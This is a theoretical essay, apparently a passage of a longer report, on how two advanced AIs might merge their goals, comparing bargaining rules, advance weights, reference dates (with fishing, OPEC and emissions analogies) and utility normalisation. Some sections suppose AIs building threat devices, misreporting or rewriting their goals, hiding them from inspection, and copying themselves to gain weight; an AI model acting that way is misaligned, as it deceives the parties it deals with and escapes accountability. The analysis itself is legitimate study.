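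When σ is between 1.5 and 2, split-the-surplus can support two outcomes. If both countries are armed, each wants to stay armed. If neither is, the first to arm would get a much larger share of the pool, but trade would shrink so much that that country would end up worse off. When σ is below 1.5, the unarmed outcome is no longer stable, because the rule leaves an unarmed country with enough of the pool to keep trade going, and a country that arms alone gains from both its larger share and the trade. Under Nash bargaining, outside options always affect the terms, so both countries arm however large the gains from trade are. When σ is above 2, both countries arm under every rule, least under equal sacrifice and most under split-the-surplus.

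Few AI mergers are likely to offer gains this large. The countries in the model need each other's goods, but a paperclip maximiser has no use for thumbtacks. In the star-system example, the merger gives it 80 paperclips and conquest would give it 120. If two AIs have entirely separate goals and compete for the same matter, the merged agent cannot give each as much as a winner could get by using everything for itself. Peace without arms would require either something that conquest cannot capture, such as knowledge only the loser has, or the prospect of a war destructive enough to make the prize much smaller.

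Garfinkel and Syropoulos also warn that their result covers a single period. If the parties have to divide the resource again later, victory can be worth more, because a winner that eliminates its rival no longer needs to arm. A merger that neither party could undo would remove that motive for war.

### Secret arms and peace talks

In the models so far, each side could see what the other had built. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) assumes that arming is secret and finds that better negotiations can make matters worse.

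Two sides contest a prize of 100 that a war would reduce to 80. Each side secretly chooses whether to become strong, at a cost of 6. Sides of equal strength have even odds in a war. A strong side beats a weak one three times in four, so fighting a weak opponent is worth 60 to a strong side. The sides then state their demands at the same time. If the demands total 100 or less, they settle, and otherwise they fight.

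In equilibrium, the two sides cannot both always stay weak, because either could secretly arm and exploit the other. They also cannot both arm and then always settle, because each would secretly skip arming to save the cost. In the best equilibrium, each side arms with 40% probability. Strong sides demand 60 and weak sides demand 40. War breaks out when both are strong, which happens 16% of the time, and only this risk discourages a side from arming.

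Now let the two sides talk first and tell each other how strong they are. Suppose the talks allow two strong sides to settle on equal shares one time in ten. For any given level of arms, this prevents some wars. But it also makes arming safer, so each side arms more often, until the added danger of meeting a strong opponent cancels out the benefit of the talks:

| Institution | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | Each side's average payoff |
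|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 40% | 16% | 46.0 |
| Direct talks | 44% | 18% | 45.6 |
| Mediator | 36% | 11% | 46.7 |

A mediator does better than direct talks because each side can report its strength privately, and the mediator can propose terms without revealing those reports. In this example, when a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator proposes a 60–40 split in the strong side's favor nine times in ten and an even split otherwise. When both are strong, it proposes an even split about one time in six and otherwise lets the talks fail, which leads to war. A strong side that receives an even offer cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, and is barely willing to accept it. Weak sides therefore do better than in direct talks, while strong sides get no more than they would by fighting, so fewer sides arm.

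Meirowitz and colleagues proved that no institution without its own intelligence or money to hand out could do better than the mediator, even though the mediator is only trying to prevent war in the current dispute, after both sides have made their decisions about arms. The mediator must be able to walk away when both sides claim to be strong, knowing that war will follow, because otherwise weak sides would also claim to be strong.

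The effects in this example are small, and the theorem covers only a limited range of costs, here from 5 to about 6.7. The result also depends on secrecy. If AIs could inspect each other's holdings before a merger, models in which arms are visible would describe them better. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would reduce arming. For AIs that cannot inspect each other, the result suggests that a procedure that makes mergers more likely to succeed can also make it safer to arrive armed.

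### The ROSE value

Some writers on AI have looked for a bargaining rule that gives threats no weight. One rule they have tried to improve on is the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, which applies when the parties can pay each other. The parties do whatever produces the largest total, then use payments to divide it according to how a purely hostile contest between them would have gone. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes this as a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other side's, so harming a rival counts as much as helping oneself.

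Suppose the paperclip AI controls a reactor. Running it for itself alone is worth 40 to the paperclip AI and nothing to the thumbtack AI, while running it for both is worth 30 to the paperclip AI and 50 to the thumbtack AI. The thumbtack AI can only make payments. The CoCo value gives the paperclip AI 60 of the total 80 and the thumbtack AI 20. If the paperclip AI then builds a device that could inflict a loss of 60 on the thumbtack AI at no gain to itself, its CoCo value rises by 30 to 90, and the thumbtack AI's falls to −10. Under this rule, the paperclip AI gains from building the device if it costs less than 30.

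The pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value as a replacement in 2022, in a post listed in *Values handshakes*, an index of writing on AI mergers. In the reactor example, the thumbtack AI gives the paperclip AI just enough to make it as well off as if it had simply pursued its own interests. Each then gets 40, with or without the device.

When both parties can act, the rule averages over who moves first. The first mover commits to an action and pays the second just enough to respond cooperatively instead of selfishly. The second mover then collects any further gain the two could make by coordinating fully. A device that destroys a fixed amount of the rival's utility, whatever the rival does, doesn't change the result, because it lowers the total by exactly as much as it lowers the payment the rival would accept.

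The ROSE value still rewards a party for what it can do for itself. If the paperclip AI improved the reactor so that running it alone was worth 50, its ROSE value would rise from 40 to 50. By design, the rule is not accumulation-neutral. It rewards productive investment, which fixed shares discourage.

A purely destructive threat can also regain some of its effect if it is conditional. An AI could build a device that harms its rival only if the rival refuses a particular deal. Under the ROSE value, such a threat can still benefit the AI that makes it, but only in proportion to what that AI gets from the deal, not to the damage the device could do. It is an open problem whether any rule could exclude these threats without also excluding ordinary conditional offers.

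Conquest is a bigger gap, because a conqueror takes things it wants. Suppose each of two parties holds half of a prize of 100, and either can start a war that would destroy 20. The ROSE value then gives each party what it would get under the outside-option rule. For example, a party with a 70% chance of winning would get 56. An army that can seize territory would therefore still improve its owner's terms, while weapons that can only destroy would not. Letting a simulated war decide a failed negotiation, as some proposals for safe Pareto improvements suggest, would not help either, because the simulation would start from the armies the parties had already built.

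## Weights agreed in advance, and the choice of reference date

All the bargaining formulas use the parties' strength at the time of the merger talks, but a weight agreed in advance does not. For example, two AI systems might agree now that any agent they later merge into will multiply the first one's utility function by 0.6 and the second one's by 0.4. The agreement fixes these numbers at signing, and the merged agent applies them from the day it starts to act, perhaps decades later.

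The weights mean little unless the parties also fix the units of their utility functions. Otherwise, a party that values paperclips could multiply its influence by a thousand by later counting them in thousandths. Agreeing on weights in advance also moves the bargaining to the day of signing, when each party already has an outside option. A party that is ahead on that day can hold out for a weight of 0.7, so it has a reason to build up strength before the talks about weights.

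Instead of agreeing on numbers, the parties can agree on a formula and apply it to the facts on a chosen reference date. For example, each party's weight might be its share of the computing power the two owned on that date. With either numbers or a formula, the weights then stay constant. Whether the parties should want constant weights depends on whether they agree about the future.

### Harsanyi's theorem

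The main argument for constant weights is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states it for a group of individuals and a moral observer who judges on their behalf. If the individuals and the observer all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, meaning they rank gambles by expected utility, and a Pareto condition links the observer's preferences to the individuals', then the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, plus a constant. In a merger, the merged agent takes the observer's place.

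The reasoning is short for two parties. Let the Pareto condition be that the merged agent is indifferent between two options whenever both parties are. Its utility can then depend only on the pair (U₁, U₂). Now toss a fair coin between two outcomes. Each party values this gamble at the midpoint of its utilities for the two outcomes, and the merged agent must value it at the midpoint of its own. A function that always turns midpoints into midpoints has no curve in it, so the merged agent's utility is

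w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + c

The constant c does not affect any choice. If the merged agent must also favour any change that helps one party and hurts nobody, both weights can be positive. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, by imagining a choice behind a veil of ignorance.

Everyone in this argument agrees that the coin is fair. Critch examined what happens when they do not.

### When the parties disagree about the odds

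In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

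No fixed weights can produce this better policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour. Above two thirds it gives the whole cake to Alice, and below one third it gives the whole cake to Bob. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these actions, but even if it uses the colour to choose between them, one owner expects no more than 20.

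Critch's theorem replaces the constant weight with one that changes:

party i's current weight is proportional to wᵢ × Pᵢ(what the machine has observed)

Here wᵢ is party i's starting weight, and Pᵢ is the probability that party i gave in advance to those observations, given the machine's actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, so Alice's weight rises to 0.9. When the parties share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel, so *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents Harsanyi's constant weights as a special case.

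The weights can shift gradually or suddenly. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent that moves on a grid for two owners. The first owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five fails. In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the second owner's weight, relative to the first owner's, by 0.8. After eight successes, that ratio had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first owner lost all its weight at once because it had considered failure impossible.

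Desai and colleagues also estimated what the second owner, who lost out, expected to receive as the agent moved. This owner stayed optimistic until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. Desai and colleagues warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell likewise note that such a contract helps only if the parties will still honour it after it has settled their bets.

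### Betting on who comes out ahead

The parties to a merger might also disagree about which of them will become stronger. Suppose the paperclip AI, A, and the thumbtack AI, B, start with equal weights, and each gives itself an 80% chance of being ahead when they merge. If A turns out to be ahead, the theorem sets the ratio of their weights at

0.5 × 0.8 : 0.5 × 0.2 = 4 : 1

so A's weight is 0.8. If B is ahead, A's weight is 0.2.

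With the two star systems, any weight above two thirds brings the leader 120 of its product and the other side nothing. Each party expects 0.8 × 120 = 96 of its own product, which beats the certain 80 that constant equal weights would bring, so both want the bet. The result depends on how confident they are:

| Each side's confidence that it will be ahead | Leader's weight | Leader's product | Other side's product | What each side expects |
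|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 120 | 0 | 84 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 120 | 0 | 96 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 120 | 0 | 108 |

Becoming stronger does not by itself change a party's weight. If both parties gave A an 80% chance, their predictions would be equally good, and the weights would stay equal even if A pulled far ahead. But if each side is confident in itself, shares under a Pareto optimal agreement again follow power. This is an inference from Critch's theorem, not a result he states. His examples concern events the players cannot influence, such as the colour of a cake.

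A party can influence whether it comes out ahead, and the bet gives it a strong motive to do so. Suppose A can turn one paperclip, and B one thumbtack, into one unit of arms, and each side's chance of being ahead equals its share of the total arms. The bet turns the merger into a contest for a prize of 120, so each side builds 30 units. Each then has an even chance of being ahead and nets 60 − 30 = 30 on average, compared with 80 under constant weights.

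If both sides foresaw that race and its even odds, neither would want the bet. The example does not fit Critch's assumptions well, because his theorem takes the parties' beliefs as given and lets only the machine act. Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals usually continue to exist in their agents' environment, and they leave the case where principals keep some control to future work. The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still does not change its mind. This is hard to believe when each side gives itself an 80% chance, since at least one of them must be badly wrong. Private knowledge of its own weapons programme might keep each side confident, but then each would want to learn what the other knows before betting. Critch lists trading information in this way, and the temptation to misreport one's beliefs, among the problems his theorem leaves open.

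Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, interprets the changing weights as the result of parties betting their influence. Each party stakes its whole weight, spreading it over the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. Here A bets 0.4 on itself and 0.1 on B, and B does the reverse. When A comes out ahead, the parties divide the whole pot in proportion to what each had bet on A, so A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2. This is equivalent to Kelly betting, which suits a gambler who values every doubling of their money equally.

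Unlike extra money, extra influence can be worth nothing. With the star systems, a party gains nothing when its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but gets everything once its weight passes two thirds. Demski reasoned that a selfish party would ignore bets that could only bring the smaller rise and care a great deal about bets that could take it past two thirds. He concluded that parties who follow the simple formula are betting for the good of the group. A commenter replied that self-interest is enough to explain the formula, because a party loses nothing by making bets that don't change the outcome. The table supports the commenter. The output changes once confidence passes two thirds, the same point at which a selfish party starts to prefer a chance of 120 to a certain 80.

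The parties could also deny that such a bet makes them better off. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish trades that rest on different tastes from trades that rest on conflicting beliefs. Someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas can both gain from a swap. Two people who bet on the price of oil because each thinks their own side has a two-thirds chance of winning cannot both be right. Gilboa and colleagues count a deal as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some single belief exists under which everyone would still prefer it. This test still allows many risk-sharing deals. An inventor who is 90% sure of success can sell half the profit to an investor who thinks the chance is 30%, because both would still want the deal if they shared the inventor's belief.

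The bet between A and B fails this test. If both believed A would be ahead with probability p, A would want the bet only if p were above two thirds, and B only if p were below one third. By this standard, constant equal weights are not wasteful, although each party thinks it is giving up 16 units of its product. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, apply a similar concern to finance and propose a way to rank markets, including some that restrict trade, when traders' beliefs differ.

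Two AIs that did not want power to affect their weights could therefore rule out bets on their relative strength and still bet on facts that neither can change, such as how much usable matter a distant galaxy holds. They would also have to rule out side contracts, because two confident parties could otherwise use one to bet resources on their relative strength.

### Why a date can start a race

A formula that sets shares by what each party holds on a reference date rewards accumulation until that date. If two parties learn that their holdings in five years will determine how they split a prize, they have the same reason to build up those holdings as parties who expect to bargain by strength. They have no such reason if the date has already passed when they learn of the rule, because nothing they do then can raise their shares.

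Using a past reference date removes the incentive to gather resources only if the rule surprises the parties. If they expect a future rule to count past holdings, they have a reason to gather holdings before anyone proposes a date. They also have a reason to keep gathering after an announced date has passed if they doubt that it will last. Governments and cartels have divided valuable rights by past or present holdings, and their experience gives some idea of how strong these effects are.

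### Fishing quotas and catch history

Judge Ikuta (2016), in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker*, describes how the United States divided the catch of Pacific whiting. Permit holders had shared one annual limit in a short season, so they rushed to catch fish before the fleet reached it. In 2003 the regional fishery council began to consider giving each participant a fixed percentage of the catch instead, with larger percentages for those who had caught more in the past.

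The National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency in charge, worried that this news would make people fish harder to build up their catch history. So when it published the plan in January 2004, it set a control date of November 6, 2003, and warned that catches after that date might not count.

The details took more than five years to settle, and the quotas took effect only in January 2011. By then, some companies' operations had grown much larger since 2003, and they sued. A district court found that the agency had not properly explained why it counted catches up to 2003 for some purposes and up to 2004 for others, and told it to reconsider. The council considered counting catches up to 2007 or 2010, heard more than seven hours of public testimony, and kept the old dates. An appeals court upheld them in 2016, almost 13 years after the control date.

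The agency gave two main reasons for keeping the date. If the council regularly abandoned control dates, each new one would encourage people to fish harder. A later date would also have rewarded people who fished speculatively after 2003, at the expense of those who heeded the warning.

The evidence that companies expanded in order to win quota is weak. They may have grown after 2003 because they were betting that the reference date would be moved later, or simply because they found whiting profitable. Heavy fishing before 2003 is also weak evidence, because the short season already gave everyone a reason to race for fish. Backdating did prevent the later catches from earning quota, but it is unclear how much extra fishing it prevented.

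Backdating disadvantages newcomers. According to the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, Alaska's halibut and sablefish quotas began in 1995, but only people who had owned or leased a vessel with landings in 1988, 1989 or 1990 could receive a starting share. Some of those who fished between 1991 and 1994 got nothing and felt that those years should have counted. A longer gap gives more people a reason to want a new date.

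Some testimony also casts doubt on whether people gather resources in advance. A witness whose remarks appear on openparliament.ca, a record of Canada's parliament, could not recall anyone investing in a bigger boat to win a larger share before a fishery moved to individual quotas, and thought it would be too risky. The witness said lobster fishers had invested heavily to catch more, without quotas in mind. This is one person's recollection, but the reasoning is plausible, because a boat is expensive and its owner cannot be sure that a quota system will come or what it will count.

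### Oil reserves and OPEC quotas

It costs much less to revise an estimate than to build a boat. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, adopted formal production quotas in 1982. *Behavioural Analysis on Oil Reserve Reports by OPEC Members* lists the volume of a country's reserves among the main criteria for allocating them. Over the next few years, several members reported far more oil in the ground, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* records:

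| Country | Year of revision | Increase (billions of barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 |

These increases total 237 billion barrels. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* uses US government data that show several of the revisions a year or two later, but the pattern is the same. It also notes that the increases came suddenly, without significant new discoveries and while oil prices were falling.

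This suggests that countries raised their estimates to win larger quotas. The Oil & Gas Journal treats that motive as one explanation among several, and some of the earlier estimates may have been too low. Quotas were also only loosely linked to reserves. Members considered production history, population, costs and debt as well, and according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge*, they never settled on a formula. Counting production history also tended to make members pump more when demand was high.

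Saudi Arabia's case shows that a country could secure a large quota by means other than its reported reserves. MERIP, a publication on the Middle East, reports that after the 1986 price crash Saudi Arabia insisted on a guaranteed quota of about 25% in return for supporting a target price of $18 a barrel. It could insist because it had spare capacity and enough money to survive low prices. Saudi Arabia raised its reported reserves sharply only later, so the increase cannot explain the guarantee, though it may have helped to defend it.

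Later events fit the quota explanation better. In *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*, Tippee (2010) notes that quotas mattered little between 2002 and 2008, when the world needed nearly all the oil members could pump. The revisions resumed after the recession cut demand and made quotas important again. In 2010 Iraq raised its estimate, and the head of its state oil marketing company suggested that future quotas might have been a factor. A week later Iran raised its own from 136.6 to 150.3 billion barrels. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil?* presumes that Iran was trying to keep its place.

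OPEC did not try backdating. Members reported their own reserves and could revise the figures at any time. If every member doubled its estimate, their relative shares would stay the same, and the race would waste few resources but make the figures less credible. A reference date would not have fixed this unless someone had verified the figures for that date. An equivalent for AIs would be a rule that counted whatever computing power each party claimed to own.

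### Emission permits and repeated baselines

Governments that limit pollution often give firms free permits based on what they emitted or produced in the past. If the permits are allocated only once, from a past baseline, a firm can't get more by polluting more today. As the economist Fowlie explains, if regulators keep updating the allocation, firms have an incentive to increase whatever activity determines the next one.

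The effect can be large. Suppose permits cost 20 each and a firm will receive 0.9 free permits in the next period for every tonne it emits in this one. An extra tonne costs the firm 20 now but brings it permits worth 18 later, so its net cost is only 2, ignoring the delay. Merger rules that reset each party's weight every ten years according to its current holdings would have the same flaw, however well the parties had chosen the first date.

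European governments ran into this problem when they allocated emission allowances for three years and then for five, leaving firms to guess whether their current emissions would count towards their next allocation. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) reports that the European Commission discouraged methods that would reward such strategic behaviour.

Even a fixed baseline can distort incentives if the rule adds conditions. The European system later introduced activity thresholds so that plants running at very low output would not collect too many free permits. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2014), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, examine the incentive to raise output just enough to pass a threshold. Suppose a plant loses permits worth 400 if its output falls below half its past level. If it is running at 45% and can reach 50% at a loss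 of 100, it gains 300 by making goods it cannot sell at a profit. A merger agreement that cut the weight of a party whose holdings had fallen too far would create a similar incentive.

The evidence that firms anticipate such rules is better than the evidence that they pollute more to exploit them. Marchioro's *Carbon Permits Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics* compares European plants that were more and less exposed to a change in permit policy, partly by how many permits they had saved up. Plants began to adjust before the change was fully in force, which supports the view that firms respond to rules in advance. But plants facing stricter policy cut their emissions more than their competitors did, and some of the overall reduction came from plants that closed, so the study is not evidence that firms raise emissions to build up a baseline.

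### Making a date hard to anticipate and hard to reopen

A reference date is most likely to surprise the parties if it falls before anyone has discussed the rule. The whiting control date preceded the public notice by two months, but the council had already begun to consider quotas that year, so well-informed companies could have anticipated them. A long reference period also limits the benefit of late accumulation. If the rule averages holdings over ten years, a party that doubles its holdings for only the last year raises its average by a tenth. The parties could also pick a day at random from a long stretch of the past, since a short burst of accumulation would be unlikely to include that day. Neither method does much against a party that began accumulating at the start of the period.

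Advanced AIs may be much harder to surprise than fishing companies. Long before it met a rival, an AI could work out that the weights in any later agreement would probably be based on something like territory, energy or computing power. A reference date early enough for companies might therefore be too late for AIs. The safest date would be one before either AI existed, since an AI cannot accumulate anything before then. But its developers could still gather resources before that date, so the problem would move from the AIs to the people who build them.

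An announced date must also withstand pressure from those who grew after it. As with Skaperdas's mixed rule, both sides will keep some arms if they see even a small chance that current strength will decide the split. The whiting case suggests some ways to lower that chance. The court sent the rule back because the agency had used different end dates for different purposes, so a single date for everyone is easier to defend. The years of delay also gave companies time to build up operations they later wanted counted. And American law required the agency to consider present participation in the fishery, so nobody could treat the old date as final until the courts had ruled.

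The agency also had a reason to keep to its control date, because it expected to announce more of them in other fisheries and giving way once would have made the others less credible. Two AIs that expect to merge only once would not have that reason. They would need a complete, verified record of holdings on the reference date, so that neither could dispute the facts later, and some way to hold the stronger party to the agreement. The record should also list the parties, so that neither can gain extra claims by copying itself later.

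## Equal weights: equal between whom, and measured how

Equal weights count every party's goals the same, however much each party brought to the merger. Unlike weights based on past holdings, they don't require a verified record of what each party owned, and nobody has to estimate who would win a war. Acquiring arms doesn't change a party's weight, so it seems to give the party no advantage. But the parties still have to decide who counts as a party and what scale to use for each utility function, and either decision can start a new race.

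### No common scale

Equal weights, like any agreed weights, mean little until the parties fix the units of their utility functions. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld asks how agents in distant parts of the universe could compromise without communicating, and gives an example with cakes. One player likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and another likes both equally. If s and v are the amounts of each flavour a player gets, their utilities could be 4s + v and s + v. But 400s + 100v describes the first player's tastes just as well, and an agent that maximised the equally weighted sum of that and s + v would give the first player every cake.

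Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 100 units of matter to divide. A values x units at x. B values x units at 10 × ln(1 + x), so each extra unit is worth less to B than the last. If B gets x units, an equal-weight agent maximises

(100 − x) + 10 ln(1 + x)

It gives matter to B until the next unit would add less than 1 to B's utility. That happens when 10/(1 + x) = 1, so B gets 9 units and A gets 91. Equal weights can thus produce very unequal shares, although 9 units give B half the utility that all 100 would. To get an even split, B would need about five times A's weight.

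The parties could first put their utility functions on a common scale, which is called normalisation. Range normalisation sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Variance normalisation gives both functions the same variance, a measure of how widely a party's utilities are spread around their average. The choice matters a great deal:

| Scale | B's units | A's units |
|---|---|---|
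| As stated | 9 | 91 |
| Equal range | 21 | 79 |
| Equal variance, counting every division equally | 32 | 68 |
| B's utility multiplied by ten | 99 | 1 |

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* judges normalisation methods by whether they give everyone an equal say. It finds that range normalisation favours a party that sorts outcomes into two classes, good and bad, over one that finds most outcomes about equally good but a few much better or worse. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. The first party rates half of them 1 and half 0. The second rates one of them 1, one of them 0 and the other 98 at ½. Both have a range of 1, but in most choices the first party has much more at stake, so it usually gets its way. The paper tentatively prefers variance normalisation, which corrects for this by multiplying the second party's utilities by about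 seven relative to the first's.

But the variance depends on which outcomes the parties count. If A and B count only two, everything to A and everything to B, variance normalisation gives B 21 units instead of 32. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that adding a duplicate of an existing option can change the result under variance normalisation but not under range normalisation. The same is true of counting proposals as separate options when they differ only in details nobody cares about, such as ink colour. The parties would also have to normalise once across all the choices the merged agent might face. If the agent normalised separately for each decision, it could choose in circles, preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

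Normalisation can bring back a reward for building weapons. With the two star systems, each AI can get between 0 and 120 of its product, so both ranges are 120. Suppose the thumbtack AI also has 130 thumbtacks at home, and the paperclip AI builds a weapon that could destroy them. The thumbtack AI's possible outcomes used to run from 130 to 250 and now run from 0 to 250. Its range has more than doubled, so each thumbtack counts for less than half as much as before. This pushes the paperclip AI's weight past two thirds, and the merged agent makes 120 paperclips and no new thumbtacks. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises a similar worry, that counting the worst outcome invites extortion. The parties could avoid this by leaving out any outcome that only a threat makes possible, or by fixing the list of outcomes before anyone can build weapons.

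*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues against normalising at all. It proposes picking the compromise outcome directly, and suggests Nash's solution as one that parties might converge on without communicating. This removes the problem of scale, but Nash's solution rewards gathering resources before the negotiation.

### Drawing the weights by lottery

If A and B both value matter linearly and on the same scale, an equal-weight agent is indifferent between all divisions of the 100 units. Any difference in the matter needed per item breaks this tie, so if thumbtacks take 1% less matter to make than paperclips, the agent makes only thumbtacks.

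The parties could instead draw the weights by lottery. They toss a fair coin and, depending on the result, build an agent that cares only about paperclips or only about thumbtacks. Each party expects 50 units, which a linear party values as much as 50 units for certain. The parties then have to agree on probabilities instead of weights, and odds based on military strength, unlike a fair coin, would reward building up arms. Parties need a lottery only where the Pareto frontier is flat, as it is here. With B's logarithmic utility the frontier is curved, so fixed weights can select any point on it.

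Whoever loses the coin toss gets nothing and has a strong reason to back out, so the parties must hand over their resources before the toss.

Critics of weighted sums see a deeper problem, which is that the merged agent cannot itself care about fairness between the parties. Its utility is a weighted sum of theirs, so with two linear parties and equal weights, it considers a 50–50 split no better than giving everything to one side. It also cannot prefer a coin toss to both of the possible results, because no gamble has a higher expected utility than the best outcome it can produce. The parties can therefore provide for fairness only when they choose the weights or the odds. If an opportunity arises that they did not foresee, nothing in the merged agent protects the side that loses from it.

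Defenders of merging reply that both parties should want a deal on the Pareto frontier, and that a weighted-sum agent, or a lottery over such agents, can carry out any such deal. An agent that also valued evenness would sometimes refuse gambles that both parties want. Suppose the agent can either divide 100 units evenly or start a project that yields 120 units for one side, chosen by a fair coin. If both parties' utilities are linear in units, both prefer the project, because each expects 60 units instead of 50. An agent that cared enough about evenness would turn the project down.

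This is a good answer if the parties can foresee what the merged agent will face and can verify each other's goals. If they cannot, they may prefer a procedure that protects each side without that knowledge, such as letting one party divide the matter and the other choose a part. They would give up some gains, including the project, but neither would have to trust what the other says it wants.

### Misreporting and rewriting goals

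Under range normalisation, an honest B gets 21 units. Suppose B claims to care only about getting at least 99 units, with utility 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Giving B 99 units then raises B's claimed utility by 1 and lowers A's by only 0.99, so the merged agent does it. The same lie works under variance normalisation.

No choice of scale removes this problem completely. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a party can sometimes gain by lying under any Pareto optimal method that doesn't let one party dictate. Variance normalisation gives some protection when the liar doesn't know what the others want. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* lists honest reporting among the properties that its proposed method "may or may not have".

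AIs that could inspect each other's code might catch a false report. But B could then rewrite itself so that the report was true. This would serve its original goals very well, since it would get 99 units instead of 21. Rewriting a goal probably takes far fewer resources than building an army, so a race to adopt demanding goals might waste few resources directly, but it would still distort what the merged agent does. If both AIs rewrote themselves to need 99 units, the merged agent could satisfy only one of them.

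Goals may therefore need a reference date, just as holdings do. The merged agent could serve the goals each AI had at some earlier date, and the parties would reconstruct those goals from records of its training. It is hard to say how well this would work, because a very capable AI may be good at working out what another AI wanted, but the other may be equally good at hiding it.

### Splitting and copying

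Giving every agent equal weight rewards a party for multiplying. If one of two parties splits into three agents, there are four agents, and its share rises from 50% to 75%. With the two star systems, three paperclip AIs and one thumbtack AI would merge into an agent that made 120 paperclips and no thumbtacks.

The result is a contest like the arms race, because each party's share now equals its fraction of the total headcount. If the prize is 100 and each copy costs 1, both parties keep copying until they have 25 agents each. Cheaper copies do not reduce the waste, because if a copy costs a tenth as much, each party makes about ten times as many and still spends about a quarter of the prize. The same rule also penalises gradual mergers. If two of three parties merge early, their combined share falls from two thirds to a half.

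The parties could give one weight to each distinct goal instead of each agent, but a copy that wanted slightly longer paperclips would then count as a new party.

Economists have studied the same problem in bankruptcy, where creditors divide what remains of a failed firm according to their claims. A bank might split its claim among its subsidiaries, or a married couple might present two claims as one. Many rules reward such moves. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (De Frutos, 1999) gives an example in which four creditors with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400 divide 400. Under a rule derived from the Talmud, the largest creditor gets 125. If it splits its claim into two of 200, it gets 87.5 for each, or 175 in total.

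Proportional division is essentially the only rule without this flaw. O'Neill (1980), in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, proved this for rules that also treat equal claims equally, ignore creditors with no claim and satisfy a mild continuity condition. De Frutos showed that the three extra conditions are unnecessary. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, found that it is enough to rule out gains from merging two claims or splitting one in two.

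The reasoning is simple when claims are whole numbers. Suppose three creditors have claims of 1, 2 and 3, and each splits its claim into claims of 1. There are now six identical claims, and each gets a sixth of the money. Since splitting cannot change any creditor's total, the three must have been getting one sixth, two sixths and three sixths before the split.

These theorems assume that the rule divides the whole amount, gives nobody a negative share, works for any list of claimants drawn from a pool of at least three, and depends only on the claims, the amount and who the claimants are. If the claims in a merger are the parties' current holdings, proportional division makes shares proportional to holdings, which rewards accumulation. So a rule that meets these assumptions and uses only current holdings as claims cannot be both accumulation-neutral and immune to merging and splitting.

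A fixed list of parties avoids the conflict. Ju and colleagues show that equal division then passes a related test, which requires that no group can raise its total by moving holdings among its members. With at least three parties and several further conditions, the only rules that pass are equal division, proportional division and mixtures of the two. Skaperdas's mixed rule has the same form as these mixtures, with arms as the claims.

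A fixed list need not forbid copying. Ju and colleagues also allow several kinds of claims, and a rule can ignore some of them. The parties could therefore create a kind of claim that nobody can accumulate. Each founding party would get one founding share, which its copies must divide among themselves. If a party split into three agents, each would hold a third of a share, and neither copying nor gathering resources would raise the party's total.

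The parties would have to trace every agent back to a founder, so that a copy could not pass as a newcomer. Genuine newcomers would get nothing unless a founder gave up part of its share. The date of the list, like any reference date, must also be hard to anticipate. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to launch as many AIs as possible before it.

### Why a stronger party would accept equal weights

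Oesterheld describes a compromise between a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. If the compromise gives their preferences equal weight, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. She would do better to refuse, so equal weighting violates the participation constraint.

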